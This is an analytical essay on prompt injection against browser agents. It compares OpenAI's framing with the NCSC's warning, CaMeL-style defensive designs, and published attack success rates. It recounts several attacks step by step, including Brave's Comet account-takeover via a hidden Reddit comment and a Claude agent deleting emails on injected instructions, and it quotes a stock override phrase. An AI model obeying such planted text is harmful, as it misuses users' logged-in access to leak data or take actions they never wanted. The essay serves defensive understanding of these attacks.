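Willison objected to OpenAI's goal of an agent that users could trust like a colleague or friend, because an AI system can't be held accountable. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. This is a good objection to the word "trust", but it counts less clearly against the comparison with fraud. Social consequences mainly discourage dishonesty, and a customer-service worker who falls for a lie has made an honest mistake.

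Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* makes a more direct objection, using the example of a drive-through restaurant worker. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker won't hand over the money. The essay attributes this to instinct, what people learn from dealing with each other, and workplace procedures. People also tend to stop when something feels wrong, and an unsure worker can ask the boss. The essay argues that language models lack much of this and are "far more gullible than people".

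People aren't very reliable either. The same essay describes a phone scammer who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. OpenAI's approach, modeled on customer service, doesn't depend on the agent's instincts because it relies on procedures such as refund limits, which work just as well when the worker is gullible.

But this only works when someone can write the limit as a rule. For a refund, software can compare the amount with a maximum. In OpenAI's example of the agent that resigned on its user's behalf, the harmful action was sending an email, which is also an email assistant's normal job. No simple rule separates a resignation letter the user wants to send from one the user doesn't, so the system must either ask the user or still rely on the model's judgement.

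### Who pays for a successful attack

Bank customers tolerate online fraud largely because someone else often covers the loss. OpenAI's terms offer its users much less protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what dots do on their behalf, including purchases, and require them to raise any errors promptly with their bank or payment provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, also limit the company's total liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows.

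The Decoder criticised the comparison with scams on similar grounds. It argued that companies can train people to recognise social engineering, but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agents, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. This criticism is a little unfair to the March post, which asks developers to limit the damage, but it fits the terms of service well.

The bank might not cover the loss either. The Consumer Bankers Association warned that the legal limit on consumers' losses may not apply when a consumer gives their card or credentials to someone who then makes payments the consumer didn't intend. It is unclear how this exception applies to AI agents.

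OpenAI came closest to the protections of ordinary banking with a payment system it launched on 13 November 2026, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without seeing the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and existing card protections still apply to "eligible disputes". The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

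The wallet addresses an important difference between prompt injection and ordinary scams. As CyberScoop noted, a scam traditionally has to persuade a person to act, whereas an injection tries to command an agent that already has the power to act. With the wallet, a deceived agent can suggest a bad purchase but can't complete it without a person. Steele reports that OpenAI wants to eventually give agents more control over purchases, so this protection may not last.

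The comparison with fraud therefore holds up fairly well for payments, because software can cap them, users can approve them and banks can sometimes reverse them. It fails for private information, because nobody can make a stranger forget what was in a medical record. The closest equivalent to a spending limit is restricting what the agent can read, as logged-out mode did in Atlas.

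## Security agencies' view that systems must be designed around a lasting flaw

On 8 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a blog post by David C that prompt injection might never go away. The NCSC drew a stricter conclusion than OpenAI, which compared prompt injection with scams that banks and their customers live with. David C compared it with SQL injection, a software flaw that programmers learned to fix, and argued that language models have no such fix.

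David C was writing for security professionals, many of whom had protected websites and assumed that the two flaws were alike. He thought this assumption was dangerous because it could lead them to choose the wrong defences.

### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a shop lets customers look up an order by typing in its secret code. The website pastes whatever the customer types between the quotation marks in this command:

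`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ''`

A customer who types K7Q2 sees one order. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the code early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now looks for every order whose code is x or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets all the shop's orders.

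In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the customer's text separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command without the customer's text. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for an order whose code is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type, because nothing they type can change the command.

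A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. It receives the user's request and the stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, so nothing fixes the command before the model processes the data.

David C still thought techniques such as marking the data more clearly were worth using, because they make attacks harder. He was warier of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He also told readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

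David C also compared prompt injection with SQL injection, which by his account peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches before better habits and safer default settings made the flaw rare. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and he feared a similar wave of breaches. If anything, the comparison is too hopeful, because a complete fix for SQL injection was already available in 2010, while prompt injection has none.

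### An inherently confusable deputy

David C suggested that developers treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an example. A company lets an AI agent handle its purchasing, with broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

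Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking and whether that person has the right to ask. A language model cannot make this check reliably because it cannot always tell whose instruction it is reading. David C therefore called such models "inherently confusable".

David C concluded that developers should estimate the damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. For the Atlas agent, that means imagining a stranger using a browser in which the user has signed in to everything. Developers can make an attack less likely and less harmful, but some risk will remain. If the system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he wrote, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

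He also recommended keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may give them away. Logging helps less against someone who practises on their own account, since those failures won't appear in the victim's logs.

### Designs that limit what a stranger's text can do

The simplest design in David C's post came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In OpenAI's tax documents example, the attacker can email the user but can't search the mailbox or forward anything from it. Under this rule, the agent would lose the ability to search and forward as soon as it opened the attacker's message, so the theft would fail even if the model tried to follow the attacker's instructions.

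The rule would also block many legitimate tasks. A user might want the agent to read a customer's email and send back the requested invoice, which the customer could not fetch alone. A browser agent would lose access to the user's accounts whenever it read a stranger's web page. According to the news site The Record, the person who made a proposal that David C had picked up from social media admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

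*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six less drastic versions of the idea. They follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

In the strictest design, the model can only pick from a fixed list of actions written by its developers, and it never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to the customer's last order or send them to the password settings.

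In a looser design, the agent sets its plan before it reads any data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan has two steps, which are to read the calendar and email him. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says, so John Doe might receive an insult instead of a schedule.

Another design gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a very restricted answer. If the agent is collecting a month's invoices, for example, each copy answers only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files. In David C's example of the recruiter, the candidate with the hidden line could still raise their own score but not affect the scores of other CVs, which is much less harmful,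 though the recruiter would still interview the wrong person.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered attacks by the user, which OpenAI's narrower definition leaves out. Someone asking a chatbot for a quote on a car might try to get it to offer a large discount. To prevent this, the system can turn the request into a database search and then delete the user's words before the model writes its reply.

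### CaMeL step by step

The two remaining designs split the work between models. Willison proposed the earlier one, the "dual LLM" pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by label, so it can have the software show the user an email summary without seeing the summary.

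In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explained a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich had found in this design. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the attacker's text.

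Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which fetches the email, gets the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
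2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only an email address at this point, so the model can't pass on a paragraph of new instructions.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
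5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user to approve it.

An email that gives the attacker's address as Bob's may completely fool the quarantined model, but the interpreter will still detect that the address came from an untrusted source. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the injection can change a variable's value but cannot issue instructions to the model that made the plan.

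CaMeL is the nearest thing to a parameterised query for agents, since it fixes the command before untrusted text arrives. It also has to track where each value came from, because a valid value can still be harmful. For example, a mail program given the wrong address sends the message to the wrong person, whereas a database given the wrong order code finds nothing.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded in their CaMeL paper that prompt injection was still unsolved. Someone has to write the system's security policies and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for approval too often get tired and say yes to everything. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but said that any system requiring ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous".

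### What CaMeL costs, and its successors in 2026

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) evaluated it on AgentDojo, a standard test of how well agents do their work and resist prompt injection. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. Under attack, CaMeL still did what the user wanted in 195 of 629 cases, compared with 356 for SecureClaw.

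A rival's test probably understates CaMeL's performance, particularly since the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-up. Still, few people would keep an assistant that failed seven tasks in ten, however safe it was. The finding that no attacks succeeded is also less important than it looks, because the test used a fixed collection of attacks. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it rules out certain actions.

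Several research groups extended or criticised that design in 2026. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, as the agent in Atlas did. The basic version used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. It prevented attackers from changing the agent's plan, but they could still tamper with what the agent saw while carrying it out. The researchers added more models to check the screen, which raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. Those models still struggled to tell fake cookie banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and an attack on the page's pixels got past them.

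*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes the more theoretical criticism that nobody has proved CaMeL's information tracking sound. The tracking can miss a leak. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the program leaves the reply unchanged, and the interpreter still treats it as harmless. But anyone who sees the "no" can infer something about what the email says. CaMeL also retries when its policy blocks an action, and an observer who can tell whether it was blocked may learn a little more each time.

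Securing each agent with CaMeL does not secure a group of agents that talk to each other. To address this, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes a multi-agent version of CaMeL, in which untrusted text can still influence which of a plan's approved branches the system follows. CaMeLoT instead checks the plan before anything runs.

These gaps are real but narrower than the original problem. A stranger who can choose between two approved branches, or learn one fact from a "no", has much less power than one who can order an agent to forward a mailbox.

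### Whether "never" follows

David C's argument applies better to today's language models than to all future AI. He wrote that "current" models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and concluded that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated. Elsewhere in the post he wrote, less carefully, that the risk "can't be mitigated". That stronger claim doesn't follow from his premise, because someone might build a model that does have such a boundary. Zverev and colleagues tried to do this with rotated embeddings, which helped, although many attacks still worked.

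Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They pointed to computer vision, where researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can fool a model and still have no complete defence. That precedent is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that a defence is impossible.

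A new kind of model might not be enough, because people often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A user may ask it to do what their boss's latest email says, or to install a program using the steps on a web page. Strictly separating instructions from data would make these tasks impossible. Without that separation, the agent has to judge which of other people's instructions the user would want it to follow, and people get that wrong too. This is a stronger reason to expect the problem to last than the one David C gave, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model works.

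Even if every model can always be fooled, developers may be able to build systems in which fooling the model does little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought careful design could achieve this, and CaMeL is an example. The claim that prompt injection will never be solved is therefore much more convincing about models than about the systems around them. For a narrow job, such as sorting invoices, developers can already make the remaining harm small. This is much harder for an agent meant to do anything on any website, because each limit that protects the user also rules out something the user might ask for.

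Software limits can also fail if people set them badly. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker, because the commands the agent needed were already approved. In other cases, the agent's output redefined the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A deterministic safeguard therefore works only if the model can't rewrite it and the permitted actions are safe.

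### What other agencies have advised

Other agencies have mostly given the same advice as the NCSC without repeating its forecast. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published a joint paper in August 2025 on "zero trust", an approach in which no part of a system is trusted by default. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the advice, which includes limiting the system's access rights and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

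The BSI also wrote a guide to attacks that hide instructions in websites, emails or code. It warned that there is currently no "single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The agency said only that its countermeasures could make attacks harder or reduce the damage, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

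The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 is stricter about deployment. Its American co-authors were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, did not co-author it, but the agencies referred readers to NIST's work on zero trust and AI risk.

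The agencies wrote that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They advised starting small and requiring a person's approval for any action with serious consequences. They said the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies wanted organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

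The word "until" leaves open whether the restriction will end. The agencies treated prompt injection as one risk among many and did not predict that it would last forever. They also recommended filters and training on attacks, so they still wanted developers to try to improve the model.

The NCSC returned to the subject at least twice in 2026 without prominently repeating the forecast. Its blog post about the joint guidance, which New Business reprinted, said that agents inherit the weakness to prompt injection and that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions, it published interim advice, with formal guidance to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the agency told organisations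 not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, to block network connections by default where possible, and to be able to halt an agent immediately.

### Where the agencies and OpenAI differ

OpenAI and the NCSC agree that prompt injection will probably remain a problem, and by March 2026 they largely agreed on how to design systems around it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and its example of limiting the refunds a gullible customer-service worker can issue are both the kind of safeguard David C had recommended.

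OpenAI and the security agencies differ over which tasks to give an agent while prompt injection remains unsolved. OpenAI let users decide when the Atlas agent could access their signed-in accounts. Stuckey's advice on logged-in mode was close to the agencies' advice, but Stuckey was asking users to be careful with a product they already had. The agencies wanted organisations to set the limits before anyone used an agent.

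Part of this difference comes from the audience. The agencies were writing for governments, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, and one successful attack on these organizations can harm many people. Someone ordering groceries through Atlas risks much less and may reasonably accept a chance of error that a power company would not.

The two sides also measure risk differently. OpenAI's case depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm each one does, so a better model can justify a wider release. David C's test starts from the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools, which better training doesn't change. An agent that only fills a shopping cart could pass, because the user can empty the cart, but one that can read and forward everything in someone's mailbox would have trouble passing if attacks ever succeeded.

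## How Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Brave described the problem

Other companies were putting AI agents into browsers where users had signed in to their accounts. Anthropic began testing its model Claude as a Chrome extension in August 2025, two months before OpenAI released Atlas. Perplexity, an AI search company, already had a browser called Comet. Google was adding an agent to Chrome, and Microsoft was adding agents to Windows. Brave, a smaller browser maker that promotes privacy, was building an agent while disclosing security flaws in its rivals' products.

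All of these companies had a commercial interest in how prompt injection was described. A company selling an agent has a reason to play down the problem, but one that does well on security tests, as Anthropic did, gains from drawing attention to those tests. Brave benefited when other browsers looked unsafe.

### Brave's attacks on rival browsers

Brave first found flaws in Comet while comparing other companies' agents with the one it was developing for its assistant, Leo. In *Agentic Browser Security*, published on 20 August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed how an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over someone's Perplexity account.

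The attacker hides instructions in a comment behind a spoiler tag. A user reading the page clicks Comet's summary button, which is the only action the user takes, and Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and looks up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page. It then starts a new login at Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end, which the browser treats as a different site where the user hasn't signed in. Perplexity emails a one-time password. The assistant opens Gmail, where the user is signed in, reads the password and posts it, along with the email address, in a reply to the original comment.

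Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. The policy didn't help here because the assistant moved between the sites with the user's own access, as a person would.

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report within two days and put in a first fix, which Brave found incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed. After publishing, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it a second time. This is what one would expect if a company could block particular attacks without removing the weakness behind them, though an ordinary software bug can also take several attempts to fix.

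Perplexity had an earlier warning from Trail of Bits, a security company it hired to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Like Brave, Trail of Bits found that the attacks worked because the assistant did not treat outside content as untrusted.

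Brave published more attacks on 21 October, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. In one, instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background were almost invisible to a person, but Comet read them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Another browser, Fellou, resisted some hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones when the user simply asked it to go to the attacker's page. Brave later disclosed a flaw in Opera's Neon browser that it had held back at Opera's request.

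In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib concluded from these cases that indirect prompt injection was "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Three browsers are a small sample for a claim about the whole category. Their explanation supports the claim better. They wrote that these products mixed the user's request with the page's text and then let the model take powerful actions, a problem that every browser agent built on a language model has to deal with.

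Brave's commercial interest does little to discredit the attacks it reported, because it described them step by step and Perplexity acknowledged the first one. That interest matters more when judging Brave's general warning. Chaikin and Sahib called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until the whole field became much safer, and in the same post promised to explain how Brave would bring it to more than 100 million users. The warning is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors because it also covered Brave's own product, but the danger evidently didn't persuade Brave to stay out of the market.

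### Unsolved or permanent

Anthropic first described prompt injection as a problem it could fix. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* compared it to phishing emails, as OpenAI would in November. It listed vulnerabilities that "remain to be fixed" before a general release, and Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers.

Anthropic published its results on November 24, the day it released the model Claude Opus 4.5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic's announcement, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, was blunter, calling prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and adding that "no browser agent is immune". The company said it was aiming for a future in which agents could do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", a goal compatible with OpenAI's December forecast.

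Google described the problem on 8 December, the same day David C warned that prompt injection might never go away. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) called prompt injection an "open challenge" and wrote that the model that plans the agent's actions was "inherently vulnerable" because it read untrusted web pages. Parker made no forecast, but the reasoning implies that the weakness will last as long as such models read the web. Google aimed to make attacks "difficult and costly", much as OpenAI hoped to make them harder and more expensive.

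When Microsoft introduced experimental agents for Windows in autumn 2025, it warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Microsoft called this cross-prompt injection and did not predict how long it would remain a danger.

Perplexity's response to Brave's reports was mostly about fixes. United Nations University noted that the company had acknowledged some vulnerabilities and said it had fixed them, but that outside researchers thought the underlying design still posed risks.

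Anthropic wrote more confidently about prompt injection in 2026 but did not claim to have solved it. In August, it released its Chrome extension to all paying customers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* said new defences had given Anthropic the confidence to do so, but still called prompt injection "a moving target". On a help page for the extension, Anthropic told users that letting Claude act on websites "still carries inherent risks" and named prompt injection as the biggest risk.

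### Anthropic's failure rates

Anthropic published far more numbers than the others. For the August 2025 pilot, it ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and without special protections the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a message that appeared to come from the user's employer, which requested the deletion for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. New protections stopped that attack and lowered the overall success rate to 11.2%.

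Anthropic reported in its product announcement that about one attack in nine still worked. The figure probably overstated the danger to most testers, because Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode that removed many of the usual requests for approval. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in a tab's title or in invisible form fields, the protections cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

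In November, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 with its latest safeguards. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 11.2% because it came from a new test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic wrote that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

That caution was justified. By August 2026 Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in its original browser evaluation, so it replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Against these, Opus 4.5 failed 17.6% of the time on its own and 16.7% of the time with the best detectors from November 2025. The 16.7% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 1%, because Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and its grading.

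The newer models did much better on the same test. Attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time with no extra safeguards. Anthropic then added detectors that scan what the agent reads and a classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) that checks each action before the agent takes it. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all of which Anthropic judged to be low severity.

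This is a large improvement, and some of the press suggested it might be a solution. When Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The harder test the next month is a good reason not to treat a perfect score as a solution. Anthropic didn't say whether its red-teamers could revise their attacks against the new classifier, as a determined criminal would try to.

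Anthropic warned in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In its browser test, Anthropic found that attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, still worked on newer models without the additional safeguards.

### Why one model can have several failure rates

Claude's failure rate in Anthropic's testing depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The September system card reports a test on coding tasks in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With detectors running, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. The 45% figure is closer to what a patient attacker could expect if the system's owner never noticed the failed attempts.

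Repeated attempts also raised attack success rates for earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that a single very strong attack got past Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time, but ten attempts raised the attacker's chance to 33.6% and a hundred to 63%. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, also varied with the task. All 200 attacks failed in one restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

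Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result so far on Gray Swan's collection of 1,804 attacks written by human competitors. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against it, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5. The order was reversed on the coding test, where the attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models. With extended reasoning and no detectors, 9.26% of attempts worked against Fable 5.1, 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic published the coding results even though its newest model did worse than the other two.

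Gray Swan's collection also changes. In July, The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate after 15 tries as 2.0%. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. The added attacks probably account for most of the rise.

Anthropic used the same collection to compare itself with competitors. The best of the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran the test, which makes the comparison more credible than one Anthropic had run alone, but Anthropic chose to publish it and came out well ahead. On the extension's help page, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. It tested only techniques it already knew to be effective, so an attacker with a new one might do better.

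### What the others measured

Google measures how often attacks on its agent succeed but didn't publish the results with its December account. Parker wrote that automated red-teaming systems build malicious sites to test the agent, and that engineers use the attack success rate to see immediately whether a change has helped. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries. A bounty can uncover flaws that Google missed, but users can't learn from it how often the agent fails.

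Perplexity's detector for malicious web content, BrowseSafe, caught 91% of attacks, according to The Decoder. The agent's model might ignore some of the attacks that the detector misses, so the attack success rate could be well below 9%. It could also be above 9% in practice, because attackers can keep rewriting an injection until the detector misses it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a later benchmark for such detectors, records when each attack appeared in real use, because attacks change over time.

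Brave showed that its attacks on the browsers could work, but didn't report how often they did. One success can't show whether the same comment would work every time or once in fifty.

### What the agents could do in signed-in accounts

Anthropic's pilot gave Claude access to the user's browser. Users could grant or withdraw access to each website, and Claude asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content.

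A year later, Anthropic had Claude ask users for approval much less often. In the general release, Claude uses the user's existing logins and by default carries out any action that the classifier labels safe and in line with the user's request. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. People readily approve repeated requests, so the change may not make the agent less safe, but a model now makes many decisions that Anthropic once left to a person.

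Google also uses a second model, the "User Alignment Critic", to check the agent's actions. It receives a description of each proposed action but none of the web page's text, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it on the page. The idea comes partly from CaMeL, the design that keeps untrusted text away from the model making the plan. But the critic is still a language model making a judgement, and Parker conceded that it has less context than the planner. Anthropic, by contrast, says on its help page that its automated check has access to the latest screenshot. This gives the check more information but also exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the screen.

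Google's design has a second layer that limits which sites the agent can use for a task. Suppose a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The agent may read the recipe site, and it may read and click on the shop's site. If the recipe page contains an instruction to open the user's mailbox, a separate checker that hasn't seen the page should block this, because email has nothing to do with the task. Google launched with a simpler version that did not keep a separate list of sites the agent could read but not act on.

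Such limits help less when the task involves the mailbox. In OpenAI's example of the stolen tax documents, the agent has to open the mail site, where it can also forward messages. The critic would have to reject forwarding a tax return as outside the task of summarising unread mail, or the user would have to refuse permission.

Chrome's agent asks for that permission at several points. Ordinary software checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and pages with medical records, and the agent needs the user's consent before visiting one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees, but this doesn't cover sites where the user is already signed in. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words. That is a weaker promise, because it partly depends on a model identifying the action as important. Google Cloud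 later described the critic as part of the protection for businesses that use Chrome's agent.

Perplexity added similar requests to Comet. In December, Evoke Security (2025) described a confirmation layer for actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order. ICAI, an Indian accountants' institute, reported new controls around logins and purchases and a visible record of what the assistant was doing in *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

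Microsoft left its experimental Windows agents off by default, required an administrator to turn them on, and ran them under accounts separate from the user's. Brave recommended a similar separation for browsers. Chaikin and Sahib wanted to make it impossible to enter agentic browsing by accident, and asked whether a browser needs to be able to send email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion.

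### How OpenAI compares

The table sets OpenAI's position on Atlas beside the other companies' statements and products.

| Company | Unsolved or permanent? | Published failure rates | Default in signed-in accounts | What it asked of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Atlas | "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | None in the launch post | Agent could use them; logged-out mode was optional | Watch the agent and consider logged-out mode |
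| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | "far from a solved problem"; later "a moving target" | Many, from 23.6% in 2025 to 0–0.3% with safeguards in 2026 | Uses existing logins; at first asked before risky actions, later approved those judged safe | In the pilot, start with trusted sites and avoid sensitive ones |
| Google, Chrome | "open challenge"; model "inherently vulnerable" | None with its December 2025 account | Limits sites by task; asks before sensitive sites, and tries to before purchases | Approve important steps or complete them in person |
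| Microsoft, Windows agents | Warned of a present risk | None with the warning | Off until an administrator turns them on; separate accounts | Understand the risks before turning them on |
| Perplexity, Comet | Acknowledged some flaws and announced fixes | 91% detection rate, not an attack success rate | Asks before sensitive actions | Confirm those actions |
| Brave, on all AI browsers | "systemic challenge"; dangerous until the field improves | None; single demonstrations | Recommended keeping agents apart from ordinary browsing | Treat agentic browsing as dangerous |

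OpenAI was more candid than Anthropic, Google or Brave about whether prompt injection is a permanent problem. All four said or implied that nobody had solved it, and Stuckey's "unsolved" in October was typical of what the industry was writing that autumn. Only OpenAI predicted that nobody was ever likely to solve it fully. The NCSC had already published a similar forecast by then, so OpenAI's was less daring than it would have been in October. Google had also given a clearer reason to expect the weakness to last.

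OpenAI was much less candid than Anthropic about failure rates when it launched Atlas. It reported thousands of hours of red-teaming, but not how often the attacks had worked. Anthropic had published its 11.2% failure rate two months earlier, for a pilot with only 1,000 users. Google was no more forthcoming than OpenAI, but Anthropic had shown that a company could publish such a figure and still release the product. OpenAI did publish test results for its models in 2026. A failure rate exposes a company to more embarrassment than a forecast does. It will be many years before anyone can disprove OpenAI's forecast that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever" be solved, whereas Anthropic's own later test made its 1% failure rate look optimistic within nine months.

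OpenAI was fairly typical in giving its agent access to signed-in accounts, and it described this access openly. Anthropic and Google also built agents that work in the user's own browser with its existing logins. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode, which Anthropic and Google did not include in their announcements. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial sites, while OpenAI's Atlas would visit a bank's site as long as the user was watching.

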